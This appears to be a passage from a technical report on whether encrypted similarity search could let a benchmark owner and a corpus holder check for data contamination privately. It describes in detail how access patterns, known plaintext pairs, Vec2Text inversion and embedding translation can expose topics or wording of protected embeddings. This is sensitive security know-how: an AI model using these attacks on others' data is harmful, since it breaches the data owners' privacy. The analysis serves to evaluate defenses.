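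Other systems search for the points nearest to a query. *SANNS* (Chen, Chillotti and colleagues, 2019) was the first to do this privately among 10 million entries in seconds. Earlier systems had handled at most 50,000. SANNS sorts the entries into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query. It computes the distances under homomorphic encryption, then uses other cryptographic tools to pick out the smallest ones and to hide from the server which clusters it searched. On average, one in ten of the neighbors it returns is wrong.

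A nearest-neighbor search always returns something, however far away it is. If A asked for ten neighbors of each item, it would learn about up to 10,000 of B's documents even if none were duplicates.

In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) have since searched a collection of 1.39 billion image embeddings, which is larger than B's. An encrypted query takes about 6 seconds, not counting network time, so A's 1,000 items would take about 100 minutes. The labeled answer was among the top ten results for 90 percent of queries, or 95 percent if near-duplicates of it count. Storing the encrypted collection would take 71 to 142 terabytes, depending on how far the embeddings are compressed.

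The system is fast because it scores only about 100,000 of the embeddings for each query. The server first scores the encrypted query against the centers of about 1,000 large groups. The client decrypts the scores, chooses the 16 best groups and asks the server to score the smaller groups inside them. The client then chooses the best 32 or 64 of these smaller groups, and the server scores the embeddings they contain.

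### What the choice of groups reveals

The server in this system can't read the query, the scores or the results, but it can see which groups the client requests. Isozaki and colleagues analyzed the requests from 10,000 queries. An observer who could link the requests belonging to each query could identify 72 percent of each large group's nearest neighbors from the requests alone, and so draw a rough map of the collection. The observer would also learn which queries resemble each other. Two queries that led to requests for the same small group had an average cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for a random pair.

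The client can hide its choices by requesting extra groups as decoys. If it picks new decoys at random each time, repeating a query can reveal the real groups, because they appear again and most of the decoys don't. Isozaki and colleagues therefore gave each group a fixed set of companions that the client always requests with it. This lowered the 72 percent to 2 percent but raised the query time from 5.9 to 15.3 seconds. With four times as many decoys, the time rose to 57.7 seconds.

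Isozaki and colleagues point out that fixed decoys make the leak coarser but don't remove it. The server still learns which set the query belongs to.

The leak would be more serious for A and B than in Isozaki and colleagues' setting, where the client owns the collection and only rents the server, which holds encrypted data. If B ran the server for its own corpus, B could read the documents in every group, so A's requests would reveal roughly what each hidden item is about. A would also learn too much. The client decrypts the scores at every stage, so A would see how similar each of its items is to tens of thousands of B's documents, including all those that don't match.

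### Where to set the threshold

Fuzzy PSI keeps those scores hidden, but how much it discloses still depends on the threshold. A strict threshold, which accepts only very similar texts, discloses little but misses many real matches. Rausch and colleagues calculated that if xDup used the stricter limits of older protocols, it would miss more than 90 percent of the duplicate registrations when allowing 16 differences between 512-bit strings, and more than 73 percent when allowing 32.

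The same trade-off applies to text. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, most pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but many duplicates scored lower. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off for one of A's items.

| Threshold (cosine) | Documents matched | Duplicates | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2,020 | 615 | 1,405 |

Lowering the threshold finds 41 times as many duplicates but also returns 281 times as many unrelated documents. For 1,000 items, the unrelated matches would rise from 5,000 to 1.4 million. A learns something from each one about B's corpus that has nothing to do with contamination.

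A and B also can't rely on a threshold from someone else's work, because cosines depend on the embedding model and the data. In Isozaki and colleagues' two large image collections, random pairs of queries had average cosines of 0.44 and 0.07. A threshold of 0.4 would probably match many unrelated pairs in the first collection and few in the second.

As with similarity-preserving hashes, a loose threshold also makes it easier to probe the other side's data, because a rough guess is enough for a match. Rausch and colleagues write that the only defense against someone who enters a long list of guesses is to limit the number of queries.

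The two parties could disclose less by revealing only whether each benchmark item has any match. But with a loose threshold, nearly every item would have one. The result would then provide little evidence of contamination, because it wouldn't distinguish an item with a duplicate in the training data from one whose subject is common there.

At any threshold, matches are only candidates until a person or a model has read both texts. If each item had up to 500 candidates, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' search, A's benchmark would produce up to 500,000 pairs, and fuzzy PSI offers no way to judge them. In xDup, representatives of the organizations meet regularly to compare the full records behind every flagged pair, including the records of people who turn out to have registered only once. A and B could settle their matches this way only by showing the texts to each other or to someone they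 both trust.

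## Similarity-preserving encryption: how it works and what it promises

Fuzzy PSI hides the distances between texts, but running it on B's corpus would take hundreds of terabytes of traffic. Similarity-preserving encryption needs far less traffic because it lets the server that runs the search see roughly how far apart the texts are. The owner of a collection encrypts each embedding with a secret key so that near vectors stay near and far ones stay far. The server, which has neither the key nor the original embeddings, can then search the encrypted embeddings much as it would search ordinary ones.

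### Why exact distances give too much away

Some earlier schemes preserved distances exactly. In ASPE (asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption), the owner multiplies each stored vector by a secret matrix, and the user multiplies each query by the inverse of that matrix. When the server multiplies an encrypted query by an encrypted stored vector, the matrices cancel out, so the result is the scalar product of the original vectors. The server can use these products to rank the stored vectors by distance from the query.

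An attacker who knows some of the original vectors can break such schemes with a known-plaintext attack. On a flat map, the exact distances from three landmarks are enough to fix an unknown position, as long as the landmarks aren't in a line. The attack works the same way in more dimensions, with the known vectors as landmarks, but it needs more of them. An attacker needs about *d* + 2 known vectors when the vectors have *d* dimensions, or 1,026 for a 1,024-dimensional embedding, according to *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

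Some later versions of ASPE disguise the distances, for example by revealing only their logarithms or squares. Liu and colleagues prove that these fail too. Squaring raises the number of known vectors an attacker needs to about half a million, but B's corpus has a billion documents, many probably from public web pages. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) adds that an attacker may learn a fixed transformation from pairs of original and encrypted embeddings, and that some methods can align two sets of embeddings without any known pairs.

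### Scale-and-Perturb

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, therefore preserve distances only approximately. Most of the later work in this section builds on their scheme, Scale-and-Perturb (SAP). It turns each vector *v* into

*s* × *v* + *λ*.

The scale *s* is a secret number, the same for every vector. The perturbation *λ* is a new vector each time, with a random direction and a length of at most *s*β/4. The owner chooses β, which controls how much the encryption blurs the distances.

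*Secure and efficient query processing in outsourced databases* (Bogatov, 2022) presents the first implementation. The owner computes each perturbation from a secret key and a random number stored with the encrypted vector. Anyone who has the key and the scale *s* can recompute the perturbation, subtract it and divide by *s* to recover the original embedding. The perturbation looks random to anyone else, and encrypting the same vector twice gives two different results.

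Suppose a collection holds three embeddings, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The second is 0.632 away from the first, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, and the third is 1.414 away, which corresponds to a cosine of 0. Scaling by *s* = 3 gives (3, 0), (2.4, 1.8) and (0, 3), and the distances grow to about 1.90 and 4.24. If β is 0.4, each perturbation can be up to 0.3 long. Adding the perturbations (0.1, −0.2), (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) gives (3.1, −0.2), (2.2, 1.9) and (0.1, 3.2), with distances of 2.28 and 4.53. The second vector is still closer to the first than the third is.

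No permitted perturbation could have reversed this order, because the two distances differ by 0.78 before encryption and SAP preserves the order of any two distances that differ by more than β. Perturbing one vector can change its distance to another by at most *s*β/4, so perturbing both can change that distance by at most *s*β/2. The gap between two distances can therefore shrink by at most *s*β.

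Scaling alone protects little, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, which scaling doesn't change. Fuchsbauer and colleagues also propose normalizing the distribution of the data before encryption and shuffling the encrypted data, both as optional steps. According to IronCore Labs' *How It Works*, the company's SAP-based Cloaked AI product reorders the coordinates of every vector in the same secret way. This leaves the distances unchanged but hides which coordinate is which.

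Choosing β is a compromise between privacy and accuracy. Bogatov reports that Fuchsbauer and colleagues proved that a β of about the square root of the longest vector's length hides about half of the input bits. For embeddings of length 1, that means a β of about 1. At that setting, SAP would no longer guarantee the order of the two distances in the example.

### What the proofs cover

Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that SAP has real-or-replaced indistinguishability. Roughly, someone who sees the encrypted data can't tell whether it contains a real vector or a replacement. This prevents one form of membership inference, an attempt to work out whether a particular record is in the collection. The guarantee can't cover every replacement, because swapping a chemistry question for a poem would visibly change the distances between that entry and the other texts.

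Fuchsbauer and colleagues also prove a form of one-wayness: it is hard to recover the original vector from the encrypted one. The proof assumes that the vectors are independent and follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Under that assumption, SAP resists attacks that look for frequently occurring vectors. They conclude that SAP hides more bits than order-preserving encryption, an older method that keeps encrypted numbers in the same order as the originals.

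Text embeddings may not fit the assumption. Web corpora contain many near-copies, whose embeddings are not independent. Documents on the same subject form clusters, so the whole collection may look more like thousands of separate clumps than a single bell curve. Many models also scale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere. The one-wayness result therefore doesn't show that SAP protects text embeddings, though it may still do so.

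Encryption that hides only the less significant half of each number in an embedding may not conceal what a text is about either, because search systems often store embeddings at half the usual precision and lose almost no accuracy.

Liu and colleagues describe SAP as proved secure against known-plaintext attacks. But their definition of security allows specified information to leak, so the protection depends on what that information includes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* that SAP does not hide the distances between encrypted vectors or the approximate order of those distances.

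Bogatov tested the protection by training a model to recover a document's words from its encrypted embedding. This model and one trained on random embeddings both scored about 30 percent on a combined measure of missed and wrong words. Bogatov concludes that SAP protects completely against an attacker who can only use the system as a whole. But the result was the same with β set to 0, when the encrypted embeddings were just scaled copies of the originals, so it probably reflects a weak attack more than strong encryption.

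### Speed and accuracy

SAP's main advantage is that the server does the same work as it would on unencrypted vectors. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, August 2026) compared SAP with three other schemes on the same hardware and data. The benchmark uses 1,000 questions and 8.8 million short web passages with 768-dimensional embeddings. The client sorts the passages into about 3,000 groups before encrypting the embeddings, and the server searches only the groups nearest to each question.

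The table gives the speed on ordinary processors at 90 percent recall, meaning that a search finds 90 percent of the ten true nearest neighbors. EMVP and BNTM compute the similarity scores under encryption, so the server can't read them.

| Scheme | Queries per second | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 48.7 | everything |
| SAP | 53.4 | distances between vectors, and the groups searched |
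| EMVP | 12.0 | the groups searched |
| BNTM | 1.1 | the groups searched |

A fourth scheme, Tiptoe, also hides which groups the client is interested in. It would take an estimated 46 seconds per query on the full collection, and in a smaller test it found at most 28 percent of the true neighbors.

SAP's small lead over unencrypted search is probably variation between runs, since the server does the same calculation in both. More importantly, Kermarrec and colleagues measured SAP's speed with β set to 0, which means no perturbation. Raising β doesn't slow a search, but it makes the results less accurate. When the server searched 64 groups for each question, recall was 0.93 at a β of 0, 0.82 at 0.5 and 0.70 at 1. Searching more groups could recover some neighbors that fall outside the first 64, but it couldn't undo the reordering that the perturbations cause.

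At the measured speed, searching the 8.8 million passages for A's 1,000 items would take about 19 seconds. Even if the time grew in proportion to the collection, searching B's billion documents would take about 35 minutes. Their encrypted embeddings would total about 6 terabytes, which B could send over a 10-gigabit connection in under an hour and a half. otFPSI would need about a hundred times as much traffic for the same comparison.

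Bogatov also tested search accuracy on 8.8 million text embeddings, whose lengths reached about 11. At the recommended β of 3.3, the search found relevant documents almost as well as without encryption, and accuracy fell sharply only when β exceeded about 9. Even a tiny β changed the order of the results almost completely, but the search still returned most of the same documents. Bogatov mainly measured whether the search returned documents that people had judged relevant, which is an easier test than finding the ten true nearest neighbors.

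Recall may also be too strict a measure for A and B, because they care less about the exact ranking than about which texts are similar enough. In 768 dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the line between any two vectors, so it lengthens distances predictably. For embeddings of length 1 and a β of 1, a calculation from SAP's definition shows that someone who knows the scale could still estimate a cosine of 0.8 to within about 0.01. That is precise enough for matching by a threshold, but it also means that the setting that lowers recall to 0.70 hides very little about how similar two texts are.

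### Two owners and one key

All of these schemes were designed for a single owner who stores data on someone else's server. Liu and colleagues assume that the owner and users are honest, keep their keys secret and don't collude with the server. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the owner gives the complete secret keys to every authorized user and none to the server. Kermarrec and colleagues also assume a fully trusted client who owns the corpus.

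A and B are two owners who don't trust each other, so we have to work out from SAP's definition what it would protect between them. Their encrypted vectors are comparable only if both used the same embedding model, the same scale and the same shuffling, if any. If A used a scale of 3 and B a scale of 5, two copies of the same text with the embedding (1, 0) would become roughly (3, 0) and (5, 0). These are further apart than A's encryptions of two different embeddings, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6).

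What the encryption protects then depends on who holds the key and who compares the vectors.

| Who compares the vectors | Who holds the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | A can decrypt B's embeddings |
| B | A and B | B can decrypt A's embeddings |
| A | only B | A must give B its embeddings to encrypt |
| A third party | A and B | the third party sees approximate distances among all the vectors |

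Using the same scale but separate keys for the perturbations would not solve the problem. Anyone who knows the scale can divide an encrypted vector by it to recover the original embedding with an error of at most β/4. For an embedding of length 1 and a β of 1, the result typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original.

The third row shows the biggest difference between SAP and the OPRF used in PSI. With an OPRF, B can apply its secret key to A's items without seeing them. SAP has no such step, so whoever encrypts a vector has to see it.

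The remaining option is to use a third party, which has the same weaknesses as it does with keyed hashes. If the third party got the key, it could decrypt both collections. Kermarrec and colleagues point out that even without the key, a server that knows or guesses the embedding model may be able to work out the topics of the clusters it sees.

IronCore Labs says its product, by contrast, uses a different scale, key and shuffling secret for each segment of data, such as each customer's, to make it harder to extract information by analyzing clusters. A and B would have to put their data in the same segment to compare it.

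### Hiding distances among the stored vectors

A server can study the distances among stored vectors even if nobody sends it a query. CAPRISE, a variant of SAP published in January, is meant to hide these distances while preserving those between queries and stored vectors. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, designed it for people who want a language model to answer questions using private documents they keep in the cloud.

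CAPRISE perturbs stored vectors by up to 3*s*β/8 and queries by up to *s*β/8, whereas SAP limits every perturbation to *s*β/4. The two limits still add up to *s*β/2, so the guarantee for queries stays the same. But two stored vectors can now shift by up to 3*s*β/4 relative to each other, which is enough to reverse the order of some distances that SAP would have preserved.

Ye and colleagues prove that the order of distances among stored vectors can change, but not that it always does. By the same reasoning as for SAP, CAPRISE still preserves the order of any two such distances that differ by more than 1.5β, which is 0.3 at the β of 0.2 used in their main test. The distances in the three-vector example differ by 0.78, so a server could still see which vector is closer. However, in a test that compared the rankings of encrypted and original distances, CAPRISE hid more than SAP at every embedding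 size.

CAPRISE also made it harder to reconstruct text from embeddings. Ye and colleagues tested this with Vec2Text, a published inversion attack, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. Encryption with *s* = 3 and β = 0.2 lowered the score from 83.0 to 12.4. But precision and recall for individual words fell only from about 95 percent to about 49 percent, so roughly half of the words still matched. Many of these may be common words such as "the", which an attacker can guess without learning anything about the text.

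The test used one attack at one setting, and the perturbation was small. If the embeddings had length 1, the perturbation changed them by at most 7.5 percent of their length, and the encrypted vectors still had a cosine of more than 0.99 with the originals. The low BLEU score shows that this attack failed to reproduce the wording, but it doesn't show that the subject was hidden.

If a third party stored B's documents and treated A's items as queries, CAPRISE would protect B more than SAP does and A less. The maximum perturbation of A's items would be half of SAP's and a third of the maximum for B's documents. Ye and colleagues compensate by adding separate random noise to each query before encrypting it. The noise makes the search less precise, so the user has to retrieve more documents and sort them after decryption. Finding the ten nearest of 100,000 stored 768-dimensional embeddings required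 retrieving 108 or 571 candidates, depending on the amount of noise.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that CAPRISE's perturbations badly distort the ranking, but in Ye and colleagues' results they come from the extra noise on the queries. Whatever the cause, having to retrieve so many candidates is a real drawback, and it would matter more to A and B than to a user searching their own documents, who is free to see all 571. If A received 571 candidates for each of its 1,000 items, it could learn about up to 571,000 of B's documents.

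Encrypting the vectors adds little computing time. Ye and colleagues needed about 80 milliseconds on one graphics processor to compute 128 embeddings and another 15 to encrypt them. Setting β takes more care because, they write, the right value may differ for each dataset and embedding model.

Liu and colleagues use distance comparison encryption (DCE), which lets the server determine which of two stored vectors is closer to a query, but not how far away either one is. Unlike SAP, DCE gives exact results. Encryption expands a vector from *d* numbers to 8*d* + 64, and each comparison takes at least four times as much work as an ordinary distance calculation. To save time, Liu and colleagues first find candidates with SAP and use DCE only to rank them, as do Wang and colleagues. The server therefore still holds a SAP copy of every vector and can calculate approximate distances from these copies.

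Using DCE alone would avoid that leak, but searching every stored vector would be slow, and A could not tell from the ranking whether even the closest document was a match.

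## What the encrypted comparison reveals about meaning

Similarity-preserving encryption hides embeddings from the server that compares them, but it reveals which ones are similar. The server's operator may be able to use this to group related texts and, with some outside knowledge, infer what each group is about. An attacker who obtains the original embeddings may even recover some of the wording.

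The subject of A's items can be sensitive even if the questions stay hidden. A third party that learned most of the items concern one kind of pathogen would know what A is worried about. B might not mind anyone knowing that its corpus contains chemistry, but the sizes of the groups would show how much of the corpus each subject makes up.

### Finding groups in the search results

A search can reveal groups even to someone who sees no distances. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that sees only the access pattern, the record of which stored texts each query returned. The server can't see the texts, the embeddings or the similarity scores, and the texts' identifiers are meaningless, but it can recognize an identifier that comes up again.

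SAGE, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, exploits how queries tend to return texts on the same subject together. They illustrate this with seven encrypted medical records and five queries that return three records each.

| Query | Records returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 |

Like MinHash, SAGE compares two records by Jaccard similarity, but it uses sets of queries instead of sets of n-grams. The weight of the connection between two records is the number of queries that returned both divided by the number that returned at least one. Queries 1 and 2 returned both record 1 and record 2, and query 3 returned only record 2, so their weight is 2/3. Records 5 and 6 always came back together, so their weight is 1. Records 4 and 5 came back together only in query 5, while queries 2, 3 and 4 each returned one of them, so their weight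 is 1/4. The seven records therefore fall into two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 7, with only weak links between them.

The server's operator now has reason to think that records 1 to 4 share a subject, but can't tell which subject from the access pattern alone. If the first group is about cardiology and the second about dermatology, swapping the two names would leave every search result the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on four collections: news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers, medical exam questions and photographs. In each test, the server watched 2,000 queries that returned 100 records each. The average weight between two records on the same topic was 6 to 25 times the average between records on different topics. (Isozaki and colleagues' homomorphic search leaked similar information through the groups that the client requested.)

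### Naming the groups

To label the groups by topic, the attacker must already know something about the collection. Both versions of SAGE assume that the attacker knows the list of possible topics. In one, the attacker also knows the topics of a random 1 percent of the records and infers the rest from their connections. In the other, the attacker has only a rough idea of how common each topic is and matches the sizes of the groups to these proportions.

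The table gives the percentage of topics each version got right, averaged over ten runs. For comparison, the third column shows the score for giving every record the most common topic.

| Collection | Topics | Commonest topic | Proportions known | 1% of topics known | Topics of queries, 1% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
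| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 21 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 27.8 | 20.3 |

With 1 percent of the topics known, SAGE did far better than guessing on all four collections. The last column matters most to A, because A's items would be the queries. SAGE assigns each query the most common topic among the records that the query returned. The medical exam questions resemble evaluation items more than the other data do, and SAGE assigned more than half of those used as queries to the correct subject out of 21.

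An attacker who knew only the proportions did worse than guessing on the exam questions and the photographs. Even the 66.9 percent on AG News is unreliable, because it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with 0.6 for the version with known topics. The attack failed mainly because it named the groups wrongly. If someone who knew the true topics had given each group of photographs its best name, 33.8 percent of the photographs would have been labeled correctly instead of 1.9 percent. With 100 topics, many groups are about the same size, so it is hard to identify them by size.

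Accuracy can stay high with only a few known examples. On AG News, knowing the topics of 0.1 percent of the articles, about 52, still gave 81.6 percent accuracy. For the photographs, 0.1 percent meant seven pictures for 100 topics, and accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. So the number of known examples per topic probably matters more than their share of the collection.

A simpler attack also works. Giving each record the topic of the known record most strongly connected to it was right for 79.8 percent of the news articles. After only 100 queries, SAGE correctly identified the topics of 80.0 percent of the news articles those queries had returned.

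### Perturbations and changing identifiers

These results came from exact searches, but Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on Quiver, an open-source vector database that supports Scale-and-Perturb (SAP) encryption. When they raised β, which controls the size of the perturbations, from 0.02 to 1.6, the share of the true 100 nearest neighbors that searches returned fell from about 99 percent to between 69 and 77 percent.

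Encryption hardly affected the attack with known topics. At a β of 1.6, it scored 84.2, 64.7, 46.9 and 27.1 percent on the four collections, all within a point of its results without encryption. The version given only the proportions fell to 61.7 percent on AG News, a drop within its usual variation.

This is probably because a record that wrongly enters the results is usually still about the same subject. It counts as an error when researchers measure recall, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants to know the topic. For embeddings of length 1, a β of 1.6 is already above the value of about 1 that would hide half of the input bits. Perturbations large enough to hide the topics would probably make the search useless.

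SAGE also does not use the approximate distances between stored vectors that a server using SAP can calculate, so its scores are more likely to understate than overstate what the server could learn.

Giving the records new identifiers once, for example by encrypting the old ones, doesn't help, because the same records still come back together. Changing the identifiers regularly can help if the server can't link the old ones to the new. Zhang and colleagues simulated a change after every 50 queries. On AG News, the attack was right 76 percent of the time if the attacker could recognize the known records after each change, but 29 percent if the attacker could recognize them only in the first 50 queries. On Yahoo Answers, the figures were 45 and 19 percent.

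The simulation assumed that nothing else would link the records. With SAP, the server could recognize a stored vector by its numbers, so B would have to re-encrypt its whole collection and upload another 6 terabytes at every change. Zhang and colleagues' attack doesn't apply to systems that hide which records a query returns, but those systems usually need more computation or traffic.

### Separate keys can mark the groups

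The section on hashes mentioned using a separate key for each group of records, a defense from record linkage. With embeddings, the keys themselves may show the server where the groups are.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* tested databases that hold documents for several groups of users. Each group has its own secret transformation of the embeddings, so that its members' searches don't return documents meant for others. One tested method was IronCore Labs' version of SAP. The test collection had 3,600 medical documents under nine sets of access rules, and no search returned a document the user wasn't allowed to see.

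The server could nevertheless tell which documents were encrypted under the same key. Using only the stored vectors, with no keys or known texts, it grouped them with a standard clustering method. The groupings scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for IronCore's version and about 0 for unprotected embeddings, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the real groups. Embeddings from one model tend to point in roughly the same direction, and each key rotates that direction differently, so the vectors under each key form a visible cluster.

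If A and B used a separate key for each subject, the server could probably count the subjects and each side's texts on each one. It would still need other information to identify the subjects.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Someone who gets the SAP key can turn the encrypted vectors back into ordinary embeddings. Researchers have shown that an ordinary embedding can reveal much of a text's wording as well as its subject.

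The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model makes a first guess at the text, and a second improves it by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. The attacker must know which embedding model the owner used and be able to run texts through it. Morris and colleagues recovered 92.0 percent of 32-token texts word for word. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published models and recovered 94.0 percent.

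Longer texts are much harder to recover. For texts averaging 81 tokens, and with a different embedding model, both teams recovered only about 8 percent exactly, but the reconstructions scored 84 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong words. In the running example, A's items average 100 tokens, so an attacker with the key might recover few of them exactly but could learn most of the words in many.

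Seputis and colleagues also found that Vec2Text worked poorly on text lengths missing from its training data. Still, it recovered 36 percent of a set of easy passwords and 4 percent of hard ones. Most passwords carry little meaning, so the embeddings must have preserved some of the spelling as well.

### Newer embedding models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to two commercial embedding models and to GTR-base, the older open model from the 94 percent result. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

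| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Reworded general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health instructions are requests that users might type into a chatbot, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that they may be easy to recover because many use stock phrases, such as those for asking about the symptoms of a disease. They didn't test how well the models could guess such phrases without an embedding, so the 47.4 percent doesn't show how much of the wording came from the embedding. If stock phrases are the reason, a benchmark whose items all follow one template could also be easy to recover.

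The figures come from one training run per model, and a more determined attacker might do better. The attack made at most five rounds of corrections, whereas the 94 percent result took 50 rounds and considered several guesses at once. Training the attack for all three embedding models took about 770 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on five GPUs, which is little computing power by the standards of AI developers.

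### Adding noise

Seputis and colleagues tested two defenses, random noise and rounding, on versions of Vec2Text that had not been trained to deal with either. They confirmed that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in an embedding made Vec2Text much less effective and hardly changed search results, so noise seemed to be a simple defense. Rounding each number to 8 bits also lowered Vec2Text's scores for matching wording, by between a quarter and two-thirds.

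Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a model to remove part of the noise from embeddings before Vec2Text reconstructs the text. With GTR-base embeddings and no noise, the BLEU score was 62.5 out of 100. With noise, a version of Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings scored only 19.2, and using the new model raised the score to 48.8. For a second embedding model, GTE-base, the three scores were 43.9, 12.5 and 31.5.

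The attack also worked on kinds of text it had not been trained on. It scored 48.7 on medical exam questions, compared with 66.9 when the embeddings had no noise. It scored only 7.9 on news articles, but these were hard to recover even without noise. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise without retraining the attack, its score on ordinary text fell from 48.8 to 39.7. All reconstructions were limited to 32 tokens.

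Their attacker sees only noisy embeddings, but can run any number of texts through the system that adds the noise. The attacker also knows that the noise follows a bell curve, and either knows its strength or estimates it by submitting the same text several times.

This weakens the evidence for CAPRISE, the variant of SAP whose encrypted embeddings gave a BLEU score of only 12.4. That test used Vec2Text, which has no step for removing noise. The noise on the GTE-base embeddings was also about as large as SAP's perturbations at a β of 1, since both leave the embedding with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original.

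SAP gives further protection against an attacker who lacks its secrets, because that attacker doesn't know the scale or how the owner shuffled the numbers, and can't encrypt texts to practice on. The noise result therefore applies most directly when A and B share a scale but keep separate perturbation keys, because each would then have slightly noisy versions of the other's embeddings, much like those in Wang and colleagues' tests.

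### Unfamiliar embedding models

Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model, so A and B might hope to protect themselves by using one that nobody else has. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this may not be enough. Its method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. The attacker needs many embeddings from the unknown model, free use of another model, and some general knowledge of the hidden texts, such as that they are in English. The attacker's own texts don't have to include any of the hidden ones.

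The method works because different models arrange texts in similar ways. If one model places two sentences close together, another usually does too, even though the numbers in their embeddings are completely different. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each model and tested it on batches of 8,192 texts. The translated embedding was closest to the correct counterpart in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of text models. On medical records, which were unlike the training data, the range was 1 to 100 percent.

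The researchers then tried to recover text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a failed energy company. They used a language model to compare the reconstructions with the originals. By its assessment, the reconstructions revealed some information about as many as 80 percent of the emails for the best pairs of embedding models. The wording was usually wrong. For instance, a message about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. Someone could not copy A's exam questions from reconstructions like these, but could learn what the questions are about.

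*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) does the translation in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while the original method takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. It also uses 60,000 texts instead of two million. It found the correct counterpart in 96 to 100 percent of cases, but Dar didn't try to recover any text.

Dar's translation is little more than a rotation, and several protection methods also work by rotating an embedding or shuffling its numbers. A similar translation might therefore undo their protection, but neither Jha and colleagues nor Dar tried it on encrypted embeddings, and SAP's perturbations might interfere.

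### Undoing the encryption with known texts

An attacker who knows some of the original texts has an easier task. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* considered a user who works with the server and obtains pairs of original embeddings and their encrypted versions. The user estimates the transformation from these pairs and applies its inverse to the rest of the collection.

Against IronCore's version of SAP, 300 pairs were enough to recover embeddings with 384 or 768 dimensions, and 400 were enough for those with 1,024. Recovery counted as successful if searches with the recovered embeddings returned at least 80 percent of the top ten results returned by the originals. These figures are approximate because the tests increased the number of pairs in steps of 100 and used a single sample of 3,500 medical texts.

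These numbers are well below the 1,026 known vectors needed to locate a 1,024-dimensional embedding from exact distances, because text embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally. In the largest model tested, 291 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation, so an attacker can learn most of what matters from relatively few examples. The perturbations limited the accuracy of the recovered embeddings (the overlap in search results leveled off at 90 to 92 percent) but didn't noticeably raise the number of pairs needed.

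With 500 to 1,200 pairs, depending on the dimension, the attacker could also encrypt new queries without the key. In a benchmark check, this would let an attacker search B's collection for any subject.

### What this means for A and B

Only two of these seven studies tested similarity-preserving encryption itself, and neither recovered any text from it. The table shows what each attack used and what the attacker needed besides the vectors or search results.

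| Study | Tested on | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | exact search and SAP | topics of some records, or rough proportions | groups and topics |
| *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* | SAP and other transformations | nothing more for groups, 300–400 pairs for embeddings | groups, approximate embeddings |
| Seputis and colleagues | plain, noisy and rounded embeddings | access to the embedding model | text |
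| Elaasar and Lopes | plain embeddings | access to the embedding model | text |
| Wang and colleagues | noisy embeddings | access to the system that adds the noise | text |
| Jha and colleagues | plain embeddings from an unknown model | many embeddings and another model | topics, some content |
| Dar | plain embeddings from an unknown model | fewer embeddings and another model | translated embeddings |

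None of the seven used a competitor's pretraining corpus, so applying them to A and B takes some guesswork. Suppose a third party without the key receives A's 1,000 encrypted items and B's billion encrypted documents. It could compare A's items with each other and see, for instance, that 400 of them form one tight group. This requires no attack, because SAP is meant to preserve the distances between items.

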